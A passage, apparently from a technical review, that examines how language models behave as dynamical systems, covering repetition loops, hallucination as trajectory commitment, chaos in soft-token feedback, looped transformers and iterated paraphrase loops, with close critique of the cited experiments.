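Pipis and colleagues show one way this can happen. They trained small transformers to find paths through a graph, using examples in which the path moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. At a junction with five branches, a model that cannot distinguish the right branch from the others splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Returning to the start still has probability 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it every time. A higher sampling temperature breaks the loop but does not correct the probabilities. When the training examples also included some wrong turns, the model's paths at T = 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

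Loops can also arise when all branches are equally good. The trained model gave some branches slightly higher probability than others. The most probable branch was the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits, so greedy decoding kept returning to branches it had already taken.

Stronger models loop less, but in 2025 they still looped sometimes. For *Circular Reasoning* (2026), Duan, Pang and colleagues wrote 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, in their thinking modes, each looped on about 5 percent. Neither Gemini nor Claude looped on AIME problems.

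Some loops can be detected before the text repeats verbatim. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by their hidden vectors and found that the text began to cycle among the same groups while its wording still varied. A detector based on these vectors caught 64 to 76 percent of loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before verbatim repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of responses without loops, so it is useful but not dependable.

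Du and Tanaka-Ishii tested whether overconfident token choices alone cause loops. They adjusted the temperature at every step to keep the randomness of the next token constant, and text still collapsed into repetition when they held it at a low level. They then weakened the most persistent directions in the cached value vectors. At a temperature of 0.7, this raised the share of runs without collapse from 8 to 56 percent. Loops therefore depend partly on what the model has stored about the earlier text.

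### Hallucination as commitment to a trajectory

After making a false statement, a model often elaborates on it. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) describes this as falling into a basin of attraction. The experiments sampled 20 completions from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, at a temperature of 0.7. For 27 prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were false. When completing a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, for instance, the model correctly named Naypyidaw three times and gave wrong answers, such as Yangon, 17 times.

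The probabilities for the first token are identical in all completions of a prompt. In 23 of the 25 cases that Akarlar analyzed, the correct and false runs had clearly different next-token probabilities as soon as their first tokens differed. This shows that the runs split early, but some difference is inevitable once the contexts differ.

To test how firmly the runs were committed, Akarlar used activation patching, which copies a hidden vector from one run into another. The patch replaced the residual stream at a single layer and the newest position, after which generation continued. Each condition had 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts:

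| Vector copied | Outcome counted | Best of 28 layers | Average over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a false run into a correct one | Text becomes false | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| From a correct run into a false one | Text becomes correct | 33.3% | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that the false outcome has a wide, stable basin and the correct one is only metastable. However, resampling the prompts without a patch gave a correct answer only 10.4 percent of the time. If a patch merely disrupted a run and let the model continue as it usually does, most correct runs would become false and most false ones would stay false. The experiment has no control that rules this out, such as patching a correct run with a vector from another correct run.

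The correction rates are also inconsistent. For a single patch at layer 20 right after the first token, the paper gives 12.5, 20.8, 29.2 and 33.3 percent in different places. It reports that patching four steps in a row raised the rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent and presents this as evidence of a deep basin, but its figures for a single patch span the same range.

Describing the outcomes as basins of attraction would require evidence that different runs approach a common state and return to it after small disturbances. The experiment measured only whether the final text was correct. A false run may also stay false simply because the wrong city's name remains in the context, where every later token can attend to it, and a plausible continuation of a text about Yangon stays on that subject.

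Akarlar also used the model's hidden vector before generation to predict how often a prompt would lead to false completions, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was not statistically significant within single categories of prompt, such as questions about invented people and places. The vector may therefore mainly reflect the type of prompt, which a reader could identify without a theory of basins.

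### Prompts as control inputs

In patching experiments, researchers change the state from inside the network. Users can change it only by adding text. In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues proposed studying prompts with control theory, the branch of mathematics that engineers use to steer aircraft and chemical plants. A controlled system follows a rule of the form

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

where s is the state and u an input that someone outside the system chooses. For a language model, s is the context and u is the text that a user adds. One can then ask which outputs some prompt of a given length can bring about, which control theorists call the reachable set. Under full random sampling every text is reachable with some tiny probability, so the question is informative only for greedy decoding or with a minimum probability of success.

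A prompt written once, before generation starts, acts as an initial condition. In a conversation, new inputs keep arriving from users, search engines and other software. The stationary distribution and the survival formula for loops describe a model that continues its own text without new input. A user can end a loop with a single new sentence, even if top-p sampling would otherwise have made the loop permanent.

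## Chaos and sensitivity when output is fed back

In ordinary generation, the chosen token is the only new information that one step passes to the next. If one run gives "yes" a probability of 0.61 and another gives it 0.62, greedy decoding writes "yes" in both, and neither number enters the next step. Some newer methods feed back a continuous vector instead. Soft Thinking, a 2025 method for reasoning models, feeds back a soft token, which is a weighted average of embeddings. Chaos theory applies most directly to loops of this kind, where the two runs continue from slightly different vectors and later steps can enlarge or shrink the difference.

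### The soft-token loop

Jones studied a simplified loop whose rule never changes. The prompt is fixed at 37 tokens and tells the model that it is talking with another AI. After it comes a single input vector x, the same size as a token embedding. One step of the loop works like this:

1. The model reads the prompt and x, and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary.
2. Softmax at temperature T turns the scores z(x) into probabilities.
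3. The program averages all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.
4. The average replaces x, and the next step begins with the same prompt.

As a formula, the step is

F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T)

where the rows of the matrix E are the token embeddings. An average of embeddings always lies somewhere between them, so trajectories can't run off to infinity. As T approaches zero, the average becomes the embedding of the most likely token, and the loop turns into greedy decoding with a memory of one token.

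Jones also varied steering, which adds α times a fixed vector to the residual stream at a middle layer. The main steering vector is the difference between the model's average internal state on eight philosophical sentences and its average on eight neutral ones. At α = 0.07, the added vector is 7 percent as long as a typical residual vector. Chaos does not require the philosophical content. In one scan, 6.8 percent of settings were chaotic with this vector, compared with 7.6 to 12.5 percent with three random vectors of the same length.

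### Why a near-tie amplifies small differences

The derivative of F describes what one step does to a tiny difference between two states. For a model like Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, it is a product of three factors:

DF(x) = (1/T) · Σₚ · J

J is the network's Jacobian, which describes how the final hidden state responds to a change in x. Σₚ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's own next-token probabilities. It is large when the probability is spread over tokens with very different embeddings. If only two tokens A and B compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p, it becomes

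Σₚ = p(1 − p)·(e_A − e_B)(e_A − e_B)ᵀ

A small change in the gap between the two scores therefore changes p by p(1 − p)/T times as much:

| Gap between the scores | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.00045 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00009 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |

When two tokens have equal scores, a small change in the scores shifts a lot of probability from one embedding to the other. The same change has almost no effect if one token is far ahead, so very little of it carries into the next step. Lowering the temperature increases the sensitivity at a tie and reduces it when one token is far ahead.

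At very high temperatures, the factor 1/T shrinks the difference between any two states, and Jones proves that the loop has a single fixed point that attracts every starting point. The proof requires temperatures in the thousands, so its bound is far from tight. In four sweeps without steering, chaos occurred only between about T = 0.6 and T = 1.9, with periodic windows inside that range.

Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, follows the competition between two tokens over many steps. Let w be the share of token A in the mixture and u = 2w − 1, so that u is 0 for an even mixture and ±1 for a pure token. If the network carries the mixture to its output scores without distortion, then

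u′ = tanh((b + Lu)/2)

L measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B, and b is a bias toward one token that both continuations share. If b = 0, each step multiplies a small imbalance by about L/2, so the imbalance grows when L is above 2 and shrinks when L is below 2. With L = 4, a 55/45 mixture becomes 60/40, 69/31, 82/18 and then 93/7. With L = 1, it becomes 52/48 and then 51/49. Repeated steps erase the original proportions in both cases, but the majority token remains identifiable only when L is above 2.

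Backour found that L was mostly above 2 in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. The experiment mixed the output scores of two separate runs, which isolates the effect of softmax from distortion inside the network. That distortion is also severe. When Backour gave models a vector that was half one word and a quarter each of two others, such as "blood", "grass" and "sky", and asked for its color, the main word's color got 99.5 percent of the probability.

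Amplification alone does not produce chaos. With a constant positive L, Backour's recursion moves u steadily toward a fixed point. Jones proves a similar result for the whole vocabulary, showing that if the transformer passed x straight to the output, each step of the loop would lower an energy and the loop could not cycle or become chaotic. So although near-ties can amplify differences in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the loop cycles or becomes chaotic only because the transformer changes x before it reaches the output.

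### Repeating text and chaos in real models

Jones ran the feedback loop in fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of sweeps, temperature alone produced chaos in eleven of fourteen models. With steering, chaos was widespread in Llama-3.3-70B and confined to a narrow band in Qwen2.5-72B.

The most detailed map covers 512 × 512 combinations of temperature and steering strength in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Jones counted a combination as chaotic if the largest Lyapunov exponent was above 0.001 and the state did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer. About 30 percent met both criteria. In most of the others, the most likely tokens formed repeating text, such as "is it is it" or paragraph after paragraph of "The existence". At some settings both loops are attractors, and the starting vector determines which one appears.

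Some of the chaos was temporary. Jones followed 192 chaotic cases from this map for 100,000 steps, and 143 had not settled into a cycle by the end. The other 49 were long transients that lasted between 600 and 97,500 steps.

The text can also look periodic when the state isn't. In another scan, with a steering vector for hostility, 182 settings were chaotic. In 65 of them, the most likely token followed an exactly repeating sequence for all 2,000 measured steps, while the token probabilities kept changing irregularly.

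### Forecasts and proofs

Near the threshold where the "is it" cycle disappears, the state moves slowly along one direction. If u now stands for its position in that direction, one trip around the old cycle takes it to

u′ = u + aε + bu²

where ε is the distance past the threshold. Jones computed a and b from the network's first and second derivatives, without fitting them to trajectories. They have the same sign, so beyond the threshold u always moves the same way, but it moves very little while u is near zero. Crossing the slow region, which Jones defined as |u| < 0.1/|b|, takes about

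n = 2·arctan(0.1/κ)/κ trips, with κ = √(abε)

At this threshold ab is about 123, so for ε = 0.00001 the formula gives 70.4. The network took 71.

Jones had used that threshold to develop the method, so the real test was the 48 advance forecasts at four other thresholds. Of these, 42 came within one trip, including all 24 in the first stage and 18 of 24 in the second, where six passages ended sooner than predicted. In the first stage, this formula was only the secondary forecast. The primary forecast, which counted discrete steps, missed once, so Jones swapped the two for the second stage. The agreement is still impressive, but the record is slightly weaker than "42 of 48" suggests.

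The Lyapunov exponent of a single loop, λ, can also be used to predict what happens when two copies of the loop exchange output. If each copy receives a mixture of its own soft token, with weight 1 − c, and the other's, with weight c, a small gap between the copies should grow at the rate λ + ln(1 − 2c). In three chaotic cases, the measured rates were within 0.051 per step of this prediction. The theory was less reliable at predicting the coupling c at which the copies would start to write the same text. One pair did so at the predicted value, about 0.05. Another should have done so at 0.09, but in runs of 10,000 steps it needed between 0.12 and 0.15.

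A simulation cannot prove that a cycle exists, because rounding might create or hide one. Jones therefore used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact values. This proved that the full Qwen2.5-0.5B map has an attracting cycle of eight steps at one setting, and coexisting attracting cycles of two and three steps at another. The chaotic cases have no such proof. The proven basins are also extremely small. For the two-step cycle, the proof covers only starting points within 2⁻⁶⁸¹ of the cycle.

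### Rounding errors and batch layout

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the sum. A graphics processor may add them in a different order when it processes a different batch of requests, so a user's result can depend on which other requests are in the batch.

Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only the batch layout between runs. By the last 500 of 1,500 steps, the text of the two runs differed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When Jones kept the layout the same, repeated runs matched bit for bit. Chaos amplifies rounding errors quickly. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 1 percent in about 107 steps.

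This protection of periodic loops depends on high precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to run language models, the vectors of the two runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including periodic ones.

Batch layout can also change answers when the context grows. Jones tested Qwen2.5-7B on 256 grade-school math problems, using Soft Thinking with its published settings. Changing the batch size from 16 to 8 changed 21 percent of the answers, compared with 2.3 percent for ordinary greedy reasoning. When both runs received the same recorded soft tokens, only 6 percent changed, so most of the changes came through the feedback. But when the same pipeline fed back only the most likely token, 17.6 percent changed, so feeding back continuous vectors was not clearly more sensitive to batch size than feeding back single tokens.

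For three stronger reasoning models, nearly all the changed answers were on problems where the model ran out of its token budget. On problems the model finished within budget under both layouts, the layout changed 3 of 480 answers with soft tokens and none of 477 with ordinary sampling.

Jones states that sampled generation with a growing context is a different system from the soft-token loop, and found no sign that chaos in the loop predicts mistakes in ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on multiplication problems whose prompts produced a chaotic loop, but the gap disappeared after Jones controlled for problem difficulty.

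### Models that loop through their own layers

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, apply the same block of layers several times before producing each token. The iteration runs in depth time, but the rule is the same on every pass, so fixed points and Lyapunov exponents have their usual meaning. Other methods feed hidden states back in generation time. Coconut, for example, uses the model's last hidden state as the next input embedding. Neither design passes the state through the output softmax on each round, so the factor Σₚ/T does not appear in the derivative.

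Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 passes. Three of them, Huginn-0125, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping, quickly approached a fixed point. The vectors still changed from layer to layer within the block, but each layer's output barely changed from one pass to the next. The fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

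The main difference in design is input injection, which gives the block the original input again on every pass. Ouro does not use it. In randomly initialized networks, every design that Blayney and colleagues tested was unstable without injection, and most were stable with it. A simplified form of the update helps explain this:

x′ = Ax + Be + R(x, e)

Here e is the injected input and R contains the nonlinear parts. If we ignore R, the state converges only if the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the radius is 1. In three converted models, the radius was between 0.45 and 0.52. At 0.5, ten passes would shrink a difference between two states to about a thousandth of its size.

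However, R can cancel this effect. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the spectral radius of the complete loop is generally larger than that of its linear part.

A stable loop can also lose information about its input. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) considers loops that receive the input only as their starting state. If the spectral radius at the fixed point is below 1, the loop reaches the fixed point easily, but the result no longer depends on the input. Convergence becomes very slow as the radius approaches 1, and above 1 the loop almost never reaches the fixed point. Injecting the input as the loop runs can avoid this problem because the fixed point can then depend on the input.

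Several developers now build stability into their models. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds a training penalty on the spectral radius at the model's current state, because finding the fixed point during training would take too much computation. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) has the model stop when it reaches a fixed point, which gives harder problems more passes. Blayney and colleagues found preliminary evidence that unstable models fail when they run for more passes than in training.

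A looped model can be useful without settling, though. One trained model in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* produces its output after a set number of passes without reaching a fixed point. Tomihari and Karakida's most accurate Sudoku solvers even had slightly positive Lyapunov exponents. In Huginn, Jones found convergence and an oscillating instability, but no chaos.

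### Is ordinary text generation chaotic?

Jaca and colleagues argue that a transformer fed its own output shows the main signs of chaos. When they disturbed the prompt embeddings under greedy decoding, about 90 percent of pairs of runs produced identical text until a single token differed. The distance between the two runs' hidden states often shrank before that point and then jumped. An exponential curve fitted this pattern poorly, so they also counted how many tokens passed before the first difference.

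Greedy decoding does not meet the condition for a positive Lyapunov exponent, which is that an arbitrarily small gap keeps growing from step to step. As long as two runs choose the same tokens, they feed back identical embeddings. The original disturbance can still travel from the prompt to later positions, but attention moves it up one layer each time, so in a model with 28 layers it is amplified at most 28 times, however long the text is. For a text of any given length, a small enough disturbance therefore changes no tokens, barring exact ties. Jaca and colleagues instead observed a finite disturbance that flips a close choice between tokens, after which the model continues from a different text.

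One of their own experiments, which limited attention to a sliding window of recent tokens, fits this explanation. With windows of intermediate size, the runs never diverged, because identical tokens filled the window and pushed out the disturbed prompt before any token choice flipped. In a chaotic soft-token loop, the gap between runs keeps growing even after the original disturbance is gone, because every new state contains that gap.

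Comparing disturbances of different sizes would be a clearer test. In a chaotic system with an exponent of 0.3, making the disturbance one tenth as large delays the separation by only about 8 steps. If the runs instead separate when a close choice flips, the chance of a flip at each step is roughly proportional to the size of the disturbance, so the separation should take about ten times as long. The model's 16-bit arithmetic makes this hard to test. Jaca and colleagues mostly used disturbances of about 0.0004, which is close to the rounding error in the model's activations, and a much larger disturbance would change the first token.

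Even a single flip can produce a positive estimate of the exponent. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so growth must stop, and the estimate depends on when it stops. Suppose the distance jumps from 0.0001 to 1. The average growth rate is 0.18 per token if the jump comes by token 50, but 0.018 if it comes by token 500. With a starting distance of 10⁻⁸ and a jump by token 50, the rate is 0.37. A true exponent would not depend on the starting distance or on when a single jump happens.

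Rounding can create a false exponent too. One common method measures how far two trajectories separate at each step, then resets the second to a fixed small distance from the first. If rounding errors are larger than that distance, they push the trajectories apart even in a stable system. In Jones's simple model of this effect, relative errors of 10⁻⁷ and a reset distance of 10⁻⁸ give a false exponent of about 2.6. Jones found such false positives in early runs with 70-billion-parameter models, and identified them by changing the reset distance and by calculating derivatives directly.

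Jaca and colleagues also found that hidden states return to similar regions for short stretches, and that the trajectories occupy far fewer dimensions than the model has. Both are common in chaotic systems, but text with recurring phrases and topics could produce them too. Some of the most regular patterns appeared when the model wrote lists or reused a template.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that language models are chaotic systems and that this may cause hallucinations. Their evidence is about depth time, where each step is a layer. They changed single numbers inside a 40-layer Qwen model and compared the resulting change in each number of the next layer with the original change. Their "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" is the logarithm of the ratio between the two. It describes one layer's response,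 and the next layer has different weights. They also define an exponent for repeated generation, but do not report measuring it.

Their other experiment set the smallest 5 percent of activations in every layer to zero, which lowered accuracy on Chinese multiple-choice questions by more than 20 percent. This shows that small activations affect the model's accuracy. The experiment does not test sensitivity to initial conditions, because it disturbs the network at every layer instead of only once at the start.

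## Loops in which a model rewrites or continues its own text

A step of generation time can also be a whole text. A program sends a model a text with an instruction such as "paraphrase this", takes the reply, and uses it to build the next input. The outcome depends on the model and the instruction, but also on the update rule, which determines how the reply becomes part of the next input. If Xₜ is the input at step t and Yₜ is the reply, the two simplest rules are

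replace: Xₜ₊₁ = Yₜ

append: Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ followed by Yₜ

In a replace loop, the state is only the latest text. It does not have to grow, so the same text can recur, and fixed points and cycles have their usual meaning apart from sampling noise. In an append loop, the state keeps growing, as in ordinary generation, until it reaches a length limit.

A single odd reply also affects the two loops differently. Suppose the model writes 100 words of a shipwreck story in each of 20 rounds, then writes 100 words about gardening. The next input is entirely about gardening in a replace loop, but only about 5 percent gardening in an append loop.

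### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds in a replace loop. The wording usually came to alternate between two versions rather than moving further and further from the original. In one sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9. Rounds 7 and 9 differ by one added word, while rounds 8 and 9 differ in five.

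To measure this, Wang and colleagues used the edit distance d, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their periodicity score compares each text with the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σᵢ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), with i running from 3 to M

Here Tᵢ is the text after round i and M is the number of rounds. The English scores include 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

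In a two-step cycle, each text must be closer to the one two rounds back than to the one just before it. τ can be high without such a cycle. If a text stops changing, it is at a fixed point and τ is 1. If every round permanently changes 5 percent of the text, texts two rounds apart differ by at most 10 percent, so τ is at least 0.90 even though no replaced wording ever returns.

The data pass this stricter test. When Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of rounds, the even-numbered texts resembled one another, and so did the odd-numbered ones, in every model. In a separate experiment with a prompt requiring varied vocabulary and syntax, texts two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68. The ranking of models by τ is less informative, because a model can also score high by changing the text very little.

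### Why the wording alternates

A model prompted to paraphrase effectively cannot return its input unchanged. Suppose a sentence has three possible wordings, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model must switch to a different one each round. If the program always picks the more likely of the other two, the text ends up alternating between A and B indefinitely. If it instead draws at random from the other two in proportion to their probabilities, a text that starts at A is back at A two rounds later 81 percent of the time. Alternation can therefore arise simply because the model cannot repeat its input and a few wordings are much more likely than the rest.

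Wang and colleagues found evidence for both ingredients. Over successive rounds, the model became more certain of its next paraphrase, and the previous text became easier to recover from the new one. The length of the cycle depended on which earlier texts the new one had to differ from. When they showed the model the two latest texts and asked for one that differed from both, the cycle had three steps instead of two.

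The experiment's selection rule also strengthened the cycle. In every round, the model produced ten candidates and the program kept the most probable one. When the program picked a candidate at random instead, periodicity fell with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable candidate also reduced periodicity, but the texts strayed further from the original meaning. The published scores therefore reflect both the model and the selection rule.

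Other changes had less effect. The alternation persisted when the program chose randomly among four prompts, when it switched among four models, and when the sampling temperature rose to 1.5. Replacing 5 percent of the text with synonyms after each round lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73. Swapping words lowered it to 0.62. Part of any such drop comes from the edits themselves, because fresh random edits make texts differ even if the model's behavior stays the same.

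Four other tasks gave similar scores on paragraphs: 0.87 for translation, 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for simplifying and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. But the translation task alternates between English and Chinese, and the style task alternates between two opposite prompts, so both have a two-step cycle by design. A high score on either task shows that a text returns nearly unchanged after two steps. Polishing and simplifying use the same prompt every time, so they are better evidence that the alternation extends beyond paraphrasing.

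### The telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model had to rephrase the previous text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and ran each chain five times. Each step passed on only the model's new reply, so even the "continue" chains were replace loops.

Instead of comparing wording, they tracked four properties: length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity. For each combination of model and task, they fitted a straight line that predicts a property after 50 steps from its starting value:

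p₅₀ = I + s·p₀

If every further block of 50 steps follows the same line, and s lies between −1 and 1, the property converges to

L = I/(1 − s)

Perez and colleagues call L the position of the attractor and 1 − s its strength. With I = 0.2 and s = 0.5, for example, the position is 0.4. A text that starts at 0.8 reaches 0.6 after 50 steps, 0.5 after 100 and 0.45 after 150.

This strength measures how little the final value depends on the starting value, not how tightly the final values cluster. If the final values were random numbers unrelated to the start, s would be about zero and the strength about 1, with the "attractor" at their average. For two Llama models, the final positivity values had two peaks, and a single straight line can place the attractor between them, where few texts are. The term "attractor" fits toxicity better, because the final values formed a narrow peak near zero.

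Perez and colleagues estimated attractor positions from the first ten steps, compared these forecasts with the texts after 50 steps, and judged by eye that they agreed. They also showed that the result of a single step can be misleading. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B at first wrote less toxic text than Llama-3-8B, but after nine steps Llama's texts were much less toxic.

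Attraction was strongest when the model continued the text, weaker when it took inspiration from it and weakest when it rephrased it. The tasks partly explain this order. A continuation is mostly new text, and the loop then discards the old text, so the starting value would lose its influence even if nothing pulled the texts toward a particular value.

### Contractive and exploratory loops

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) proposes sorting such loops into three regimes. A contractive loop eventually settles in one cluster of similar texts, an oscillatory loop moves among several recurring clusters, and an exploratory loop never settles. Tacheny compared texts by converting each into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and rescaling the similarities between embeddings to match human judgments.

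Tacheny ran two 50-step replace loops with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. One prompt asked for a slightly more fluent version with the same meaning. Similarity between consecutive texts ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and Tacheny classified the loop as contractive. The other prompt asked the model to summarize the text and negate its main idea. Similarity between consecutive texts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, no clusters appeared, and he classified the loop as exploratory.

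The prompts clearly led to different behavior, but the published texts do not fit the labels well. From step 3 to step 13 of the "contractive" loop, music is said to "bridge" divides in every odd-numbered text and "transcend" boundaries in every even-numbered one. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of alternation. The two wordings have nearly the same semantic embedding, so the loop can be stable in meaning while its wording oscillates. The number of clusters also depends on the permitted cluster radius. As Tacheny raised it from 0.1 to 0.3, the number of clusters in the same 50-step run fell from five to two and then to one.

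The "exploratory" loop alternates even more clearly. From step 20 to step 50, every even-numbered text describes reality as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered text describes it as fixed, objective or ordered. Tacheny's method could not detect this cycle because it builds clusters from consecutive texts with a similarity of at least 0.8 and tolerates at most two exceptions in a row. In a cycle between opposites, neighboring texts are always dissimilar. Comparing each text with the one two steps back would have been a better test.

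Kaplanski ran similar loops with GPT-4o-mini but labeled them differently. The paraphrase loop was "oscillatory", partly because of a score that takes the distance between neighboring texts and subtracts the average distance between texts two steps apart. The summarize-and-negate loop was "absorbing", because its texts settled into a fixed template of a summary followed by its opposite, though each run kept its own topic. The models, exact prompts and measures all differed, so it is unclear from the labels alone which of these caused the disagreement.

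### Disturbing a loop that has settled

If a loop has settled into a basin of attraction, it should recover from a small disturbance but leave the basin after a large one. Kaplanski tested this with 30-step append loops in which GPT-4o-mini continued a text and the program kept only the latest 12,000 characters. At step 15, the program added a passage from late in another run that had started from a different text.

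To locate a run, Kaplanski embedded the last 4,000 characters of the running text, reduced the vectors to ten dimensions and sorted them into 12 clusters. "Raw switching" means that a disturbed run ends in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same start. A stricter measure requires the run to change cluster at the moment of insertion and still be in that new cluster at the end. Each row of the table comes from 200 runs:

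| Tokens inserted | Raw switching | Excess over control divergence | Moved at once and stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 points | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 points | 7% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 23 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 points | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 points | 16% |

The raw switching rate passes 50 percent with about 40 inserted tokens, or two sentences. This rate overstates how fragile the loop is, because the control divergence is already 34.7 percent and the insertion adds at most 32 points. With 400 inserted tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. Of these, only 32 ended in the new cluster, while 13 returned to the old one and 24 ended somewhere else.

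The kind of text also mattered. In smaller experiments, off-topic passages produced raw switching rates of only 22 to 26 percent, whether they were 20 or 400 tokens long. These rates are below the control divergence in the main experiment, so a control rate from one experiment may not be valid for another.

Runs showed little sign of sinking deeper into a basin over time. If they did sink deeper, later insertions should switch fewer of them. Inserting a 200-token passage switched 60 percent of runs at step 5, 54 percent at step 15 and 62 percent at step 25. However, a run disturbed at step 25 has only four steps left to recover.

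### How much history the loop keeps

With a 12,000-character limit, an inserted passage drops out of the running text after 10 to 15 steps. Kaplanski therefore repeated the experiment with a limit so high that the loop never lost any text. This version also reports how many runs moved at once and ended anywhere outside their old cluster:

| Tokens inserted | Moved at once | Ended in the same new cluster | Ended outside the old cluster |
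|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 68% | 29% | 53% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 51% | 79% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 32% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 41% | 78% |

With the limit, the corresponding figures for 400 tokens were 16 percent in the same new cluster and about 36 percent outside the old one, although the run counts above give 28 percent for the second figure. Kaplanski concludes that lasting departure depends on how much history the loop keeps. This is plausible, because a passage that stays in the input can influence every later reply.

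However, the comparison at 400 tokens does not isolate the effect of memory. At step 15 the running text was about 10,000 characters long, and 400 tokens add roughly 1,600, so the limit had not yet removed anything. Yet 68 percent of runs changed cluster immediately with full history, compared with 34.5 percent in the limited loop. Among the runs that moved, similar shares stayed in the new cluster, 43 percent with full history and 46 percent with the limit. Nearly all of the difference between the loops therefore arose before the limit could have had an effect. It could be explained by the two experiments having been clustered separately.

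The highest rates of lasting departure come from insertions of 1,500 tokens or more, which Kaplanski tried only with full history. A cleaner test would use the same large insertions and the same clusters in both loops. It would also measure lasting departure in undisturbed runs as a baseline, because a run can leave its cluster through ordinary drift.

### A basin effect that weakened in longer runs

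With full history, the share of runs that stayed in the same new cluster fell from 51 percent at a dose of 1,500 tokens to 32 percent at 2,000, then rose to 41 percent at 3,000. Kaplanski measured the dip by comparing the share at 2,000 tokens with the average of the shares at 1,500 and 3,000, and found it was 14 percentage points lower. The dip could mean that different doses push runs into basins of different stability.

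The long insertions combined passages from several runs, which may have caused the dip by scattering the disturbed runs. Repeating a single passage instead gave 44, 32 and 40 percent, so the dip remained.

About half of the dip came from when the program recorded the new cluster. When Kaplanski waited three more steps before recording it, the dip shrank to −0.065. The embedding covers the last 4,000 characters, and a 1,500-token insertion is about 6,000 characters long, so right after the insertion the embedding describes only the inserted passage and none of the model's response. This also explains why nearly every run "moved at once" at these doses.

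Kaplanski then extended the runs to 80 steps and kept the original cluster boundaries. The dip shrank from −0.143 to −0.039. The share at 2,000 tokens had risen to 46 percent, while the other two shares had changed little. The original dip may therefore have reflected how long the runs took to settle rather than a difference between basins. A lasting effect is still possible, because the 95 percent interval at the end runs from −0.158 to 0.068, which includes both zero and the original dip. Kaplanski also designed this analysis after seeing the dip, so it still needs an independent test.

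### Overwriting the state of a replace loop

In Kaplanski's replace loops, inserted text had a seemingly far larger effect, changing the final cluster in 90 to 98 percent of runs. These runs do not test whether the old state was stable, because the program replaced the model's reply with the inserted text. In a replace loop the reply is the entire next input, so replacing it is equivalent to starting a new run from a different text.

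Kaplanski therefore tried a second method. The model saw the passage while writing one reply, and the program then removed the passage and passed on only the reply. Each percentage below comes from 50 runs:

| Loop | Tokens inserted | Passage stays in the state | Passage shown for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append: continue | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append: continue | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Replace: paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
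| Replace: paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace: summarize and negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace: summarize and negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Most of the apparent fragility of the replace loops disappears in the last column, where the program no longer overwrites the state. The replace loops now switch less often than the append loop, which keeps the affected reply in its history. In the append loop, showing the passage for one step gave rates close to the 35 percent control divergence from the main experiment, so a single exposure may have had little effect there.

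### The model, the update rule and the measurement

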